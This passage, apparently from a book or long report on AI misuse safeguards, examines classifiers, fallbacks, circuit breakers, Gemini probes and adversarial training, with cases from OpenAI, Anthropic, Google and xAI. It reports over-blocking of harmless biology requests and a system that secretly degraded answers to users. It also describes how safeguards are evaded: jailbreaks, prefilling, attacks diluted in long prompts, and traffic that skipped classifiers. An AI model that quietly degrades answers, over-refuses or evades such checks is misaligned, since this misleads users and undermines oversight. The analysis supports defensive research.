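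A fast classifier first checks whether text relates to biology. If it does, a reasoning model assigns the text to a category in OpenAI's list of biological threats. The list distinguishes help with weapons, detailed laboratory assistance that could serve good or bad purposes, and general scientific explanation. The system blocks text in the more dangerous categories. It scans all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to external tools, and final answers. The fast classifier differs from Anthropic's probe, which looks for harmful exchanges directly instead of sorting them by topic.

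OpenAI published accuracy figures for both stages. The topic classifier caught 96.0% of biology-related text (its recall), and 73.7% of what it flagged was about biology (its precision). False flags at this stage did little harm, because a flag only leads to a closer check. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of dangerous content with a precision of 64.7%, so about a third of what it flagged should have passed. These figures come from a deliberately difficult test of jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version and borderline cases labelled by biologists, so they can't be converted into a false-positive rate for ordinary users. OpenAI said that it had favoured recall over precision and that the safeguards would sometimes block safe uses.

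The monitors back up the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Without the monitors, the agent responded safely to 87.9% of hard prompts from testers with biology-related doctorates. OpenAI also bans accounts that seek help with biological weapons, and it was building a programme to give vetted researchers a less restricted version. Testers at FAR.AI, an outside safety research organisation, spent 40 hours on the agent and found three partial vulnerabilities. The system card acknowledges that relying so heavily on monitoring could make it a single point of failure.

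OpenAI extended this approach to its main models in August 2025, when it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) refers to GPT-5's biological safeguards. GPT-5.4 Thinking was also OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. Many of the safety scores in its card measure the model without other safeguards. For example, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy on that basis, and it expects fewer violations in actual use because other safeguards catch some of them.

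The capabilities that these safeguards have to contain have since increased again. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained in a separate post that its safety plan for such a model has to deal with malicious users both during development and before deployment.

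## What classifiers cost the users of a live model

The refusal rates in Anthropic's papers are averages over ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. In June 2026, the company launched Claude Fable 5 with much broader classifiers, and users noticed immediately. The model's first three months provide the fullest public record of how classifiers burden users and what a developer gains from them.

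### One model under two names

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, to a limited group of security teams and infrastructure companies under a programme called Project Glasswing. It said it hoped to offer the same level of capability to all its users once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June, Anthropic launched two versions of the model's successor. It gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, and released Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with a new set of classifiers, to everyone.

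The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a copy of it. When they flag a request, the system passes it to a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It affects users much less than a refusal would, because they still get an answer from a strong model.

In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback. The company said that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. Comparing the 5% with the 0.05% of queries that the company's newest classifier design flagged in testing requires knowing how many queries a session contains. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, about 5% of 100-query sessions would contain at least one flag. If sessions averaged only ten queries, the same 5% would mean that the classifiers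 were flagging about one query in 200.

It is also a poor guide to how any particular user is affected. Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, whereas Fable 5 fell back for most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said it made the change because it had begun to worry about well-resourced groups as well as novices, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models, which had not been trained for the task, predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did. The virus is used in gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

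If 2% of sessions concerned biology and all of them fell back, they would account for less than half of Anthropic's 5%, and the average would still look acceptable. A molecular biologist would in effect be using Opus 4.8, while a novelist might use Fable 5 for months without a fallback.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch, though the same question soon got a normal answer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the over-blocking became a running joke and described unnamed users whose sessions stopped in the middle of a task. A stopped session is worse than a slightly weaker answer for someone who has left the model to work alone for hours.

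Security professionals also had reason to complain about false positives, because looking for vulnerabilities in one's own software resembles looking for them in someone else's. But Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported mixed feelings among experts, including warnings that the guardrails might not be sufficient.

Anthropic's tests of the classifiers were fairly encouraging. Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks when the classifiers were set to block flagged requests outright, although nobody in that test was trying to evade the safeguards. In a reward programme, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and didn't find one. But the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt.

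Business customers also lost some privacy. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, so that it could investigate attacks that span many requests. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. A customer with confidential records might still mind the retention more than the occasional fallback.

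### Eighteen days off the market

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls on it and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

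The suspension arose from the government's concern that the model's safeguards were too weak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic disputed the decision from the start. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quoted its objection that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic later tested the method and found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in playing the bypass down,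 but it named the models, and others with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. It also wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

Part of the disagreement was about what a classifier should block. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. The company calls this extra band of blocked requests a safety margin, and it made Fable 5's much larger than in any previous launch. Many of the false positives that annoyed users were therefore intentional. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method reached only requests within this margin, which were for routine defensive work.

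The company trained a new classifier anyway. It blocked the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. These false flags affected a different and probably larger group than the biology block did, since programmers are among the main users of these models.

The episode also exposed a weakness in release value. A safeguard lets a developer release a model only while the people with the power to stop the release trust the safeguard. One report of a borderline bypass was enough to take Fable 5 away from every user, including those who had never asked it about security. Anthropic responded by starting to draft a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to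 use, and how easily others could find it. With an agreed scale, a developer could argue that a bypass was minor before a government acted on it, and might feel less need for such a wide margin.

### What waiting would have cost

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing.

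Users could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results and symptoms, or use it to study biology, with far fewer interruptions. Doctors could get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% figure therefore reflects the improvement for the general public much better than the improvement for biologists. Anthropic didn't accompany it with a figure for how many dangerous requests the new classifier catches. The company confirmed only that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that could serve good or bad purposes.

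By then, users also lost less when a request was flagged, because flagged requests now went to the newer Claude Opus 5. A developer can make its classifiers less of a burden on users by improving the fallback model, without changing the classifiers.

In the same post, Anthropic said it had known that blocking almost all biology queries would frustrate legitimate users. It launched Fable 5 anyway because waiting for much more precise safeguards would have delayed general access "by weeks or months".

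This is an unusually clear statement of release value. The classifier allowed Anthropic to put Fable 5 on sale in June, even though it didn't make the model better at anything and made it worse for anyone who asked about cells. The narrower biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, so the company's estimate of the delay seems about right. The estimate could be off if looking after a live product slowed the work, or if learning from live traffic sped it up.

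By a rough calculation, launching with the blunt classifiers cost Anthropic much less than waiting would have. Suppose each week of general access to Fable 5 was worth 100 units to Anthropic, beyond what it would have earned with its older models. Waiting 59 days would have cost about 840 units. Launching with the classifiers cost at most 5% of that, or 42 units, assuming the flagged sessions were worth as much as the others and gained nothing from the new model. Attributing the 18-day suspension entirely to the early launch adds only about 260 units. The calculation leaves out lost goodwill and any harm from misuse, but the goodwill would have to be worth a great deal to reverse the result.

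Anthropic's earlier actions support the explanation it gave two months after its unpopular decision, which would be weak evidence by itself. In April, it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and made general release conditional on better safeguards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards. In its June launch announcement, it said its priority was to release the model safely as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Publicly delaying a launch until a safeguard is ready is the kind of separate evidence required for the ledger of adoption decisions.

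The classifiers did not make Fable 5 more capable. Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity classifiers, is as good on ordinary work and far better on the tasks those classifiers block. Anthropic was prepared to release Fable 5 in June only with the classifiers, so the public would not have had the model without them. Calling that a capability payoff would stretch the term to cover anything that helps a product reach the market.

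The conservative launch lost Anthropic some goodwill. The interventions had become a major criticism of the company among developers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla isn't a neutral witness, since his business benefits when customers spread their work across several models, but Leike's argument about competition predicts this sort of loss.

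By September, Anthropic was advertising fewer interventions. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reported that the newly released model had 60% fewer false positives for cybersecurity. Axios reported more cautiously that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. These claims differ because a classifier can also intervene less often by missing more attacks. Axios also reported 85% fewer interventions for biology and medicine, which is probably the August improvement again rather than a second cut of the same size.

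All of these percentages come from Anthropic and are relative to a baseline it chose. The July classifier had increased false alarms in coding, so if the company measured the 60% from there, part of the improvement only undid that increase. The direction of the changes is more convincing than their size. The company also announced that large customers would be able to keep their data in cloud storage they control later in the year, which would address the complaint about retention.

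### Who the other restrictions protect

Fable 5 launched with another restriction, which Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the system card. When a prompt appeared to be "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, the system would lower the quality of the answer subtly enough that the user could not tell. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called this "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, found it "shockingly hostile". By late the following evening, Understanding AI reported, Anthropic had given in and would now openly send such requests to Opus 4.8, as it did with flagged questions about biology.

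Hidden degradation harms users much more than an open fallback to a weaker model. Users who know that a weaker model answered can rephrase the question or go to a competitor. Without that knowledge, they may act on a bad answer, and an academic measuring the model's abilities may publish a score that is too low. Hidden degradation also affects people whose work has nothing to do with building models, because they can't be sure that the system has classified their requests correctly.

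The restriction could benefit everyone if faster AI progress is dangerous, because it would slow some of that progress. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of the dangers from its own models, in which the company discussed how other developers use Claude to advance their AI work. But Anthropic also uses Claude heavily in its own research. A restriction that slows competitors and exempts Anthropic looks mainly like protection for its commercial lead.

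The distillation classifier is harder to judge because it also serves a commercial interest. Anthropic argued that a copy of Fable 5 could spread nearly the same capabilities without the safeguards, and that it had already found large-scale attempts to copy Claude for developers in authoritarian countries. That danger is real, since nobody can make the owner of a copy run Anthropic's filters. But a company would want to stop competitors from copying its most expensive product even if the product were harmless. Thezvi supports the restriction but points out another drawback for users, which is that the company has to hide much of the model's written reasoning to make copying harder, and that reasoning would help people see what the model is doing.

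Commercial self-interest is enough to explain both measures, so neither is much evidence of whether labs adopt unprofitable safety methods. The biology block is better evidence because it sent paying customers to a weaker model on a subject where Anthropic was eager to sell, and it gave the company no protection against competitors.

### Exemptions for verified users

A developer can return some of the lost capability to customers it trusts by switching off a classifier for them and leaving it on for others. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 from the first day, and it planned to let more security organisations apply. For biology, it planned to offer a small number of researchers a version of Fable 5 that kept the cybersecurity safeguards but dropped those for biology and chemistry. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it says gives professionals in the field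 access to several Claude models with more permissive safeguards for biology-related work.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach. When it released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it was already preparing a less restricted version for vetted biology researchers. It also restricts access to the most powerful cyber features of GPT-6 Astra.

These programmes replace some blocked answers with paperwork. A drug company can fill in the forms and show that it is what it claims to be. A student, an amateur, or a researcher at a small institution in a country where the developer has trouble checking applicants may not be able to, and will keep getting the weaker model. Verification also wins back some of the developer's most valuable customers, which makes it easier to keep a strict default for everyone else.

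Governments can also influence who gets access. Anthropic expanded access to Mythos 5 in consultation with US officials, and after the June suspension it restored the model first to American organisations that the government had approved.

Verified access is only as safe as the checks on who receives it. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had been accidentally giving a similar exemption to a very large group of people.

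### The contractor gap

Anthropic relies on contractors for some of the human feedback it uses in training. Its biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms those contractors used from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with the classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access over those eleven months, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in the Risk Report it published on 14 August 2026, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes at length.

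The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges, so no reviewer would have seen them. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic judged that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it considers in its safety planning. The company thought such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026.

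To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the other 440 came from exercises in which contractors were supposed to attack the model. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations that might have had good and bad uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

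Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is plausible, but it depends heavily on how well one model picked out the right transcripts, since people read only 92 of them. There were no classifier flags to examine during the gap. A classifier that flagged 0.05% of exchanges, as Anthropic's newest design did on ordinary traffic, would have flagged about 66,500 of the 133 million, though most of those flags would have been false alarms.

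A few contractors also obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview with no biological classifiers blocking its answers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the problem within 90 minutes.

For eleven months, until about two months before Fable 5 launched, contractors could ask Anthropic's earlier models about biological weapons with no classifier to block the answers. The classifiers were in production during that time, but they did not cover all traffic. Sharma and colleagues had measured how hard it was to trick the classifiers, and later papers reduced the cost of running them. Neither kind of research could reveal that a whole category of traffic bypassed them. Thezvi similarly wrote that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there was a good chance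 they had avoided them altogether rather than found a jailbreak.

Anthropic corrected its previous Risk Report, from February 2026, which had not considered the contractor platforms. It raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low, and wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed. It hoped the disclosure would prompt other developers to check their own systems for the same gap. When The Next Web covered the report, no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

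## Circuit breakers and probes inside the model

For eleven months, a single setting kept Anthropic's classifiers from running on its contractors' traffic. This was possible because the classifiers were separate from the models they guarded. A safeguard in the model's weights would have been present wherever the model was used.

The best-known circuit breaker method comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They started from the premise that refusal training leaves the dangerous ability in place, so a jailbreak only has to get past the refusal. Attackers have countless ways to do that, and training against the known ones may not stop new ones. But instructions for making a nerve agent are much the same whichever jailbreak produced them, so circuit breakers disrupt the model's representations of the harmful text, the patterns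 of numbers that encode it.

### How representation rerouting works

The paper's main technique, representation rerouting, uses two collections of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful text, and the retain set contains text the model should keep processing as before, including ordinary instructional conversations and XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

When a model already refuses harmful requests, including one in the training text may put the model into its refusing state, and the training would then disrupt the refusal instead of the harmful answer. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and kept only the answers. For Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, they also added refusals to the retain set.

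Training involves two copies of the model. One stays frozen, while the other gets a small number of extra, adjustable weights. Both copies process the same text, and the training algorithm compares their representations at a few chosen layers. For text from the circuit-breaker set, let r be the frozen copy's representation and r′ the trained copy's. The rerouting loss is

L_reroute = max(0, cos(r, r′)), where cos(r, r′) = (r · r′) / (‖r‖ ‖r′‖)

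The cosine depends only on the directions of the two representations. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Training reduces the loss by turning r′ away from r. The loss reaches zero when the two are orthogonal, and turning r′ further leaves it at zero.

For text from the retain set, let h and h′ be the two representations. The retain loss is the distance between them, so it penalises any change at all:

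L_retain = ‖h − h′‖

At step t of a training run with T steps, the total loss is

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + α(t/2T) · L_retain

where α is a constant. At the start, all the weight is on rerouting. Halfway through, the split is 75% to 25%, and by the last step the two losses count equally. Ignoring the retain loss at first does little harm, since the two copies begin identical and there is nothing yet to restore.

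### An example with two numbers

Real representations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the geometry. Suppose the frozen model represents a passage from a weapons recipe as r = (3, 4), which has length 5. Before training, the copy to be trained has the same representation, so the cosine between the two and the rerouting loss are both 1.

Partway through training, r′ might have moved to (5, 0), where the cosine is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.6. If training continues until r′ = (4, −3), the numerator becomes 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, so the cosine and the loss are both zero. The new representation is as long as the original but has no component along it. If later layers continue the recipe in response to a component along (3, 4), that component is now gone. Moving r′ further, to (−3, −4), would lower the cosine to −1, but the loss would still be zero.

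A harmless passage's representation might have drifted from h = (2, 1) to h′ = (2.3, 1.4), a distance of 0.5. If the harmful representation r′ is still at (5, 0) halfway through training, the total loss is α(0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.575α. Training can reduce this loss by turning r′ further from its original direction or by moving h′ back toward h.

The rerouting loss doesn't specify where the harmful representation should end up, and a space with thousands of dimensions has many orthogonal directions. The model may therefore produce nonsense when the circuit breaker works. Zou and colleagues considered steering the representation towards a refusal instead, but left that to future work. They also tried the loss from RMU, an unlearning method that pushes representations towards a random direction, but training failed to converge.

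### The results reported in 2024

The team attacked its models with methods that had played no part in the training. One was GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply. Another was prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with attack success as the percentage of harmful requests the model fulfilled:

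| | Original model | With rerouting | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 38.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Prompts rewritten by another language model (PAIR) | 18.7% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 |
| Open LLM (knowledge and reasoning) | 68.8 | 68.3 | 71.9 |

Rerouting cut average attack success on Mistral-7B, another open-weight model, from 76.7% to 9.8%. A version that other researchers had adversarially trained against GCG did slightly better than the rerouted one on GCG, but much worse on most of the other attacks.

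Cygnet, the team's own version of Llama-3-8B, combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. It beat the original model on both capability tests, but the gains probably came from something other than rerouting, because both scores fell slightly with rerouting alone (middle column). The best estimate of rerouting's effect on capability is zero or slightly negative.

Rerouting also cut compliance under an image-based attack by 84% in a model that takes images as well as text. In tests of AI agents, it reduced harmful actions by similar amounts, even when the attacker forced the agent to begin its response with a particular function call. But models trained only on examples of cybercrime resisted other kinds of harmful request less well than models trained on broader categories.

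Rerouting doesn't make a model more expensive to run, and the team reported a loss of less than 1% on capability tests. By Leike's measures, that is a very low alignment tax. But these benchmarks don't count harmless requests that the model refuses. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, rerouting raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3-8B and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. When Anthropic tuned its 2025 classifiers, it allowed the refusal rate to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations. Llama's increase of four points is eight times that limit, though the two tests used different selections of conversations and the circuit breakers covered many more kinds of harm.

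### What later evaluations found

A re-evaluation later in 2024 found that the original paper had overstated part of its robustness claim. The evaluations from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this finding, although they come from teams promoting rival defences.

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to reason about whether a request is safe before answering. They reported that it balanced resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts better than models several times larger that used circuit breakers. The larger models had an advantage, because Kim and colleagues measured compliance with harmless prompts using XSTest, which Zou and colleagues had included in their retain set. Kim and colleagues found that without XSTest in training, this compliance fell slightly for the rerouted Llama and drastically for the rerouted Mistral,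 which produced gibberish.

The most favourable later result comes from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which reported that Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers refused 16.5% of harmless test prompts, while a version with ordinary refusal training refused 39.5%. On Llama-2-7B, the rates were 17.0% and 51.0%. Refusal rates this high suggest that the test used harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the type the rerouted models had learned to answer from XSTest. A model can handle such prompts well and still refuse more of its ordinary traffic, so this result does not necessarily contradict the increase on WildChat. The advantage was also much smaller on Mistral, where the refusal rate was 27.0% with circuit breakers and 8.5% with the paper's own method.

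*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reported the most recent and lowest robustness figure for circuit breakers. It tested them on 100 GCG attack prompts and judged the model's response safe in 65% of cases for Llama 3 and 74% for a second model. The attacks on Llama 3 therefore succeeded 35% of the time, compared with the 2.5% that Zou and colleagues had reported for GCG. The gap is too large to be chance, since the margin of error with 100 prompts is about nine percentage points either way. The paper's own defence, which needs no training, scored 99% and 87% on the two models.

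The test itself may explain some of the gap. *From Detection to Refusal* describes circuit breakers as mapping attacks to a predefined refusal direction, the variant that Zou and colleagues left for future work. If the experiment followed that description, it did not test rerouting. The two papers also used different models to judge whether an answer was harmful. The 65% is therefore weak evidence about the exact level of protection, but together with the earlier re-evaluation, it gives labs good reason to test rerouting themselves before relying on the 2024 figures.

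### Has any frontier lab used rerouting?

No frontier lab appears to have publicly documented training a released model with representation rerouting. However, in February 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a draft Risk Management Framework that cited the paper by Zou and colleagues and listed circuit breakers, along with refusal training and filters, as examples of safeguards it "may potentially utilize" (xAI, 2025). The draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development.

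The finished framework that xAI (2025) issued in August no longer listed circuit breakers. It listed safety training, system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), and input and output filters. xAI kept these three types of safeguard in the versions it published in December (xAI, 2025) and the following June (xAI, 2026).

The company's reports on individual models match the shorter list. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a refusal policy in the system prompt and filters for subjects such as biological and chemical weapons. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) adds that xAI trained Grok 4 Fast on demonstrations of correct refusals. With its safeguards on, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of the harmful requests in xAI's own tests, even when testers added jailbreaks. If xAI believed those figures, it may have seen little need for a new training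 method. Grok 4 did worse as an agent, completing 14% of harmful tasks on a public benchmark.

The strongest hint about commercial demand comes from Gray Swan, where Zou and several co-authors worked. Their paper called input and output filters cumbersome and resource-intensive, but Gray Swan's *Runtime Defense That Evolves as Fast as the Threats* advertises a filter called Cygnal. It sits between users and a model, or between an agent and its tools, and classifies every prompt, response and tool call. Customers can set their own thresholds and choose whether the system blocks, flags or rewrites what it catches. Gray Swan claims on the page that frontier labs trust it for safety work before release, but doesn't claim that any of them trains models with circuit breakers. The product suggests that a filter was easier to sell, but it doesn't mean that Gray Swan has lost faith in rerouting, because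 a company can sell a filter to customers who have no access to their model's weights.

A lab could be using rerouting without documenting it, since labs publish few details of their post-training and might keep quiet about a defence to avoid helping attackers. But labs also have reasons to publicise safeguards, which do more to help them release a model if governments and customers know about them. Anthropic, for example, has published long papers on its classifiers. Two years of silence about a well-known method therefore makes widespread use somewhat less likely. The change in xAI's list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the draft never said that xAI had used circuit breakers, and the later versions don't say that it tried and abandoned them.

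Circuit breakers are neither a counterexample to the strict claim about capability payoffs nor much evidence for it. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers also had no capability payoff, and they were much more expensive to run. If labs cared only about running costs and capability, circuit breakers should have spread first. Refusals of harmless requests, doubts about robustness, or the difficulty of fitting circuit breakers into a production system must have mattered more.

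### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind instead reads the model's representations without changing them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that the company's researchers developed to detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. They chose to monitor prompts because training a model to reject harmful requests wasn't robust enough by itself. They used probes because checking every exchange with a second, equally capable language model could double the cost of the service.

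Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard for any detector to identify, because they resemble both legitimate security work and the ordinary coding questions that make up much of the traffic.

Long prompts caused a further problem. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so an attacker can hide a short harmful request among libraries of harmless code. The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. If ten harmful tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 6 each and the other 990 score −1, the average is (60 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.93, and the probe treats the prompt as harmless. In Google's tests, a linear probe of this kind missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts.

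Taking the highest score solves that problem but causes another. In a long harmless prompt, some token is almost bound to score high by accident. One of the probes that worked this way wrongly flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The probe that the researchers selected for further tests is a compromise. It averages the scores within a sliding window of ten tokens and then takes the highest average. In the example, the window that covers the harmful passage averages 6, so the probe flags the prompt. A single odd token that scores 6 among neighbours at −1 produces a window average of only (6 − 9) / 10 = −0.3, and the probe ignores it. (The real probe gives tokens in the window unequal weights, which it learns in training, and combines several such scores.)

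| | Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | Long harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with simple average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers selected a probe trained only on short prompts.

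To compare detectors, the researchers combined their errors into one score. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity. They explained that attacks are very rare in real traffic and that they wanted the probe to flag almost no ordinary prompts. This weighting allows more interruptions for security professionals than for other users, and the selected probe flagged 6.7% of the test's short, harmless cybersecurity questions.

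The probe's error on this combined measure was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A cascade, in which the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, had a lower error than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. However, the last column of the table shows that the probe missed more than two fifths of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The researchers concluded that their techniques did little against attackers who adapt.

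They nevertheless report that their findings informed a successful deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. The error rates come from research tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, not from the live system. But Anthropic also uses probes on Claude, so two leading labs have now published both how their probes are designed and that they use them. Probes are therefore a much better test of the strict claim than circuit breakers.

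### Why reading may be easier to adopt than rewriting

Zou and colleagues compared probes with rerouting. They trained the probes on the same data they had used for rerouting and set the thresholds so that both methods refused about the same share of WildChat conversations. Across five types of test on Llama-3-8B, average attack success was 32.6% for the original model, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network as the probe, and 3.1% with rerouting. The attackers didn't know about the probes or try to evade them, so the real gap may be wider. Probes performed worse than rerouting in this comparison, but they are the method labs have documented using.

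The compute needed to run the two methods doesn't explain that, since both need almost none. The Gemini paper's main text argues for probes over classifier models but doesn't compare probes with changes to the weights, so the reasons below are inferred from how the two methods work.

Unlike a probe, rerouting changes the weights that produce all the answers, and the retain loss protects only the kinds of text that someone thought to include. Mistral, for example, produced gibberish when XSTest was left out of the retain data. After any change to the weights, a careful developer would have to repeat its tests of coding, translation and everything else it sells. With a probe, the developer needs to test only what it flags, and can run it on live traffic without acting on its decisions, as Anthropic did with its 2026 classifiers.

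A probe also produces a score, so the developer can choose how to respond to a flag. It can run a second classifier, switch to a weaker model, record the exchange for an investigator, or ignore the flag if the user is a verified biologist. If users complain, it can change the threshold the same day. With rerouting, changing the threshold requires another training run, and exempting biologists requires keeping a second version of the model. A user who triggers a circuit breaker by mistake may also get nonsense instead of an explanation. Zou and colleagues suggested adding a probe that detects when the circuit breaker has acted and displays a message. If a developer needs the probe anyway, it is unclear how much the rerouting adds.

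A developer may have to retrain its probes for each new model and would also have to repeat rerouting, so neither method has an advantage here.

These advantages also depend on the developer running the model itself. Users who download an open-weight model can leave out a probe, as they can any other filter. Rerouting is built into the weights they download, although further training might undo its effect. If Google and Anthropic favour probes for convenience, developers of open-weight models have the most to gain from rerouting.

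## Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave, train it to behave properly on those inputs, and then search again. Representation rerouting, by contrast, is supposed to work no matter which attack someone uses. Adversarial training is older than chatbots, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all described using it on products they sell.

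### The search and the update

The standard formulation comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole procedure as one optimisation problem:

min_θ E₍x,y₎ [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input such as a photograph, y is its correct label, and θ is the model's weights. The loss L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. An attacker can add a change δ to the photograph, but only from a set S of allowed changes, such as those too small for a person to notice.

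In the inner part, max, the attacker looks for the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible. E averages this worst-case loss over the training examples. In the outer part, min, the developer adjusts the weights to make that average as small as possible.

Suppose three permitted versions of a photograph give losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 2.3. Ordinary training uses only the original, whose loss of 0.1 produces only a small correction. Adversarial training uses the version with a loss of 2.3, for which the model gives the correct label a probability of only 10%. After the update, a different version may have the highest loss, so the search must be repeated.

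For images, the search is fairly easy because the gradient of the loss shows, for every pixel at once, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the loss. The attacker changes each pixel slightly in that direction, moves the image back into S if it has left it, and repeats.

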